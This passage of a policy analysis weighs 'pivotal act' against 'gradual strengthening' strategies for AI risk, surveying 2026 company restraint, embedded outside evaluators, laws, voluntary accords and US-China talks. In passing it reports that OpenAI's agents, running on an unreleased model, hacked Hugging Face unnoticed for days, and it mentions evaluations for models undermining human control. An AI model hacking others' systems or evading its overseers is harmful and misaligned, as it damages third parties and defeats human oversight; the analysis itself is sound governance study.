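Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without either model. If the new model makes it 2.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by about 1.3 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by about 5 to 8. If the new model makes it four times as fast, those delays grow to 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company only slightly in normal times and most after a big jump, when people most need time to understand the new model. But safety work is exempt, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

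| Step | State in early December 2026 | Cost to the company | Alone or together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Completed | Part of its lead | Alone |
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Completed | Two weeks or more | Alone |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | In effect | A planned product | Alone |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Under way, with no outside check | At least six weeks, partly recovered | Alone |
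| Anthropic waits 14 days to use new models in capability research | Announced | Probably small | Alone |
| Companies admit outside evaluators | Started, on very different terms | Some secrecy and staff time | Separately, after similar promises |
| Companies slow down by agreement | Only statements | None so far | Together, if it happens |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have come closest to copying each other's restraint by admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic promised them permanent access on September 12, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own reports, disclose how much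 access they had, and do no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and its position seems to have softened within days.

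On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information from their reports but cannot veto their findings, and METR can object publicly to the removals. The removals can still be extensive, as they were in METR's November report on Anthropic's research. SecureBio, another evaluator, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

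OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, is narrower. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will check whether models try to undermine people's control of them. The non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

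Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the fired employees, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" in the same report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise.

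The Race to the Top has therefore worked in a weaker form than Amodei describes. OpenAI followed Anthropic's example when no law required it to, but it gave evaluators much less than it had promised. Better evaluation also doesn't slow developers down unless a company or a regulator acts on what the evaluators find.

### Slowing down together

Companies have publicly agreed that the field should slow down. After Amodei's first essay on September 12, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all backed his direction. The following Friday, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow progress for consumers. Karnofsky had warned in 2022 that deals to avoid a race might violate antitrust law. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so if they win, only coordinated slowdowns, which keep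 a careful company from falling behind, will be penalized.

By early December, there was no sign that any company had slowed down under an agreement with another. The memo by Altman and Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards before passing each new level of capability. But according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, it didn't say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

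An agreement among American companies might also not last long enough to matter much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants an early pause to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a major effort to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic's delay could be valuable if a few extra months of work are enough for alignment, but if alignment takes years, companies have shown far too little restraint so far.

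The fifth crux is whether careful developers will restrain themselves and cooperate. They have restrained themselves for weeks or months, and Anthropic has stayed at or near the front. This mildly supports gradual strengthening. The weaker pause policy and the lack of any joint slowdown moderately support the pivotal-act view that competition limits restraint.

In the earlier invented example, rivals had a 20% chance of joining a leader's pause if the pivotal-act view was right and a 60% chance if the gradual view was right. If rivals didn't join, someone who had given the pivotal-act view a 50% chance would raise that to 67%. The real record supports a smaller change, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work in the summer in response to their own failures, and rivals have had only days to respond to Anthropic's latest delay.

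Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay. According to Huamani, Amodei thought the US government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. Until it does, a company that wants its rivals to slow down can do little more than slow down first and hope they follow.

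## What governments have done

Only a government can make an unwilling company slow down. Amodei wants the US government to help companies agree on a pace, and Karnofsky's 2022 plan relied on governments to find and stop dangerous projects. Governments now pay far more attention to advanced AI than they did in 2022. A few have become good at testing it, but governments have been much slower to give themselves the power to stop dangerous projects.

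### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes the summit's declaration, in which China, the United States, Britain, the EU and others warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also cites a poll in which 70% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The summit took place only 17 months after *AGI Ruin* was published, and MIRI has admitted that it did not expect policymakers to take the danger so seriously.

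The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced models. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one became CAISI. They have tested Mythos Preview and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which no government could have done in 2022. But both institutes need a developer's consent to test a model before its release, and neither can block a release.

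In October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. No government could punish a company for changing its mind, so Anthropic was free to weaken its pause policy in February 2026.

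The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about AI's economic promise, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign its declaration. Britain complained that the text did not adequately address national security, so its refusal doesn't mean it had stopped worrying about AI's risks. Still, the governments agreed on less in Paris than they had at Bletchley 15 months earlier.

### Who can compel a developer

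The European Union has the strongest legal powers over advanced AI outside China. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model and, as a last resort, order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

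The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began 20 days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, and more than five years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the attack, because the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model.

The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is some evidence that the EU moves slowly, but it matters little to the dispute over pivotal acts, because these duties govern how people use AI and have little to do with whether a model could overpower anyone.

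In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. It relies mostly on publicity because it doesn't let the state block a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

The maximum penalties are also very different. The Commission could fine a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to 3% of that, or about 11 days of revenue. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, or less than 11 minutes of revenue.

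Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt to override them through a defense bill also failed. That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

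Britain has excellent testers at its AI Security Institute but no law on frontier AI. The government promised one in July 2024, and in September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill. If the institute found a model too dangerous to release, it could only try to persuade the developer not to release it.

China's government could probably stop a domestic developer faster than any other government could. It has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, including security assessments, and it added rules for humanlike AI companions in July 2026. These rules mostly cover content and the treatment of users, and they don't limit how capable a model may be. Chinese companies still publish the parameters of very strong models.

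### Self-policing in Washington

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release. He seemed to be reacting to the models' hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If so, a demonstration of danger led a government that was hostile to regulation to act, as Christiano hoped demonstrations would, but the government only asked companies to cooperate.

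The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. They also agreed to have an internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, check that the monitoring works, and to have an independent board committee make sure that any problems get fixed.

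The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose its own. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord adds more to the commitments of the other four companies. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

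Trump also signed two executive orders, the only documents he signed that day that had legal force. One required officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other relaunched a government website with a chatbot.

The accord lets developers decide whether to release a model. Guest and colleagues had explained in 2023 why such an arrangement might be too weak. A model can be safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else, because other people would bear much of the harm. The researchers suggested a licensing system in which regulators could block particular releases.

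In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of tougher rules for AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors would check the developers' safety plans every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models.

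The lawmakers later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only weaker state laws and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

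A Senate draft would go further by giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is close to what Guest and colleagues wanted. Neither proposal had become law by the start of December.

The November elections make some federal law on AI more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But voters who dislike data centers may be thinking of their electricity costs rather than the dangers of AI. Trump can also veto any bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators.

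### Nearly five months after the break-in

The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of warning that gradual strengthening depends on, because it was alarming and public, and everyone survived it. These were the main official steps over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | No, still a bill |
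| September 14 | The press reports on the Senate draft | No, still a draft |
| September 25 | The US and China announce a dialogue and an incident channel | No |
| September 29 | Trump and six companies sign the accord | No, voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials | No, it will write a report |
| November | House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | No |
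| December 3 | Accord companies agree on dates for their first steps | No, voluntary |

Some of these measures would probably have happened without the attack. Obernolte and Trahan, for example, had already published their draft. The accord looks more like a response, since unintended hacking by models is one of the few dangers it names. Trump signed it ten weeks after OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible, which is quick for a government. The EU and state laws do bind developers, but legislators had passed them before the attack.

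The December dates allow a comparison with the pace of AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. That second date is 202 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, then

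growth = 2^(202 ÷ 129) ≈ 3

so AI could handle tasks about three times as long by the time the first minimum standards were due. The delay is also about as long as the usual lag of open-weight models, whose developers in China have not signed the accord.

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about February 1, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The House caucus may be more useful in an emergency. Its members, more than two dozen so far, plan to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to quickly work out what caused an AI incident and advise Congress, but they can't order a company to switch anything off.

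### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Critch's pivotal process and MIRI's halt would each need this kind of contact between the two countries.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted to talk about slowing down. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CAISI, part of his administration, had estimated that spring that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed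 American executives' calls to pace AI development as "fear-mongering". Each government may therefore see a proposal to slow down as a trick by the other.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing models before release. He also wanted nobody to have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

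In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The United States has no general federal requirement to report such incidents, so the channel depends partly on the same legislation that is stuck in Congress. It also depends on companies noticing what their AIs are doing, and OpenAI did not notice anything suspicious until six days after Hugging Face had locked out its agents.

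Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop either country from training a more dangerous model.

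Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. But he thought talking could help each side understand the risks.

### Paying for defenses and watching foreign projects

Gradual strengthening needs someone to pay for defenses that no company will profit from. Britain has made the clearest start, with £1 billion for its National Biosecurity Centre and £100 million for an AI lab. In the US, Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years for standards and testing. That is about $100 million a year, roughly the value of the free use of one model that Anthropic promised Project Glasswing's members.

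None of this money would replace a hospital's vulnerable computers or pay the volunteers who still have thousands of Anthropic's reports to deal with. Governments could find such sums if they saw the need, since they routinely spend far more on conventional defense. Bessent has named a different priority, saying the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Keeping that lead may help the United States respond to attacks, but it also commits the country to building more capable AI as fast as it can.

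Karnofsky's plan and MIRI's halt both require a way to detect and stop a dangerous project in another country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that governments should build this ability before they agree on when to use it. The same monitoring would help against terrorism, so even people who doubt that AI will escape control have a reason to want it. Large projects are still fairly easy to detect because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but the MIRI team warns that this could change.

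The United States has struggled to track even its own companies' chips. Until the Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company suspected of smuggling, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its trade blacklist until November 2026, but says it followed proper procedure.

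Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, and House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. But a halt would need similar checks on every large stock of chips, including those China makes itself, and inspectors both sides trust. No government has publicly shown that it has anything like this. A state could try to sabotage a foreign data center, but that would be closer to the standoff Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted than to agreed enforcement.

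### Late, or too late

An optimist can point out that much of this did not exist in 2022. Two governments can now measure dangerous abilities, the EU can order a model off its market, and the American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at two summits in three months. Most of the missing measures have already been drafted. Governments often legislate only after a disaster, so several serious proposals after an attack that hurt nobody may be a better response than one should have expected.

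Governments can also act quickly when a leader wants them to. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November, Trump lobbied the board, which reinstated the executive within 11 days. A president with that much influence could probably get a company to stop a dangerous training run. The obstacle in the United States is therefore mostly a lack of will, which another incident could quickly change.

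The pessimistic reading is that the leading developers are American, and the one government with full authority over them has chosen to let them police themselves. It revoked its earlier reporting rule and has tried to weaken state laws. If an AI able to overpower people arrives before January 2029, this administration will probably still be in office. A sudden change of mind would also come too late, since engineers and diplomats would need time to set up an inspection system.

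The pessimists have the better case on governments' power and speed, and the optimists on their attention and technical skill. This is only mild evidence for choosing between the two 2022 strategies, because Christiano also thought a feeble response quite likely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a warning like July's had a 90% chance of producing no new binding limits by December if the pivotal-act view was right, and a 75% chance if the gradual view was right. Someone who started at 50% for each view would now give the pivotal-act view about 55%. A binding federal limit would have lowered that to about 29%, so a law passed in 2027 and enforced against a large company would still be much stronger evidence than the inaction so far.

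Gradual strengthening needs governments to do what companies can't or won't, such as making hospitals replace unsafe systems and stopping a developer who ignores every warning. If governments don't do this, careful developers have to stay ahead of everyone else indefinitely and rely on defenses that many people never install.

Weak regulation does almost nothing to help a pivotal act succeed. It doesn't help a company align its AI or extend a lead of a few weeks over its American rivals. It might make secret preparations easier, since no official can insist on seeing a company's internal models. But a government that is slow to pass safety laws may still react violently to a threat to its own power, and China's government would be watching too. If, to use invented numbers, weak regulation cuts gradual strengthening's chance of success from 30% to 15% and leaves a pivotal act's at 5%, the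 act looks better by comparison but is no more likely to work.
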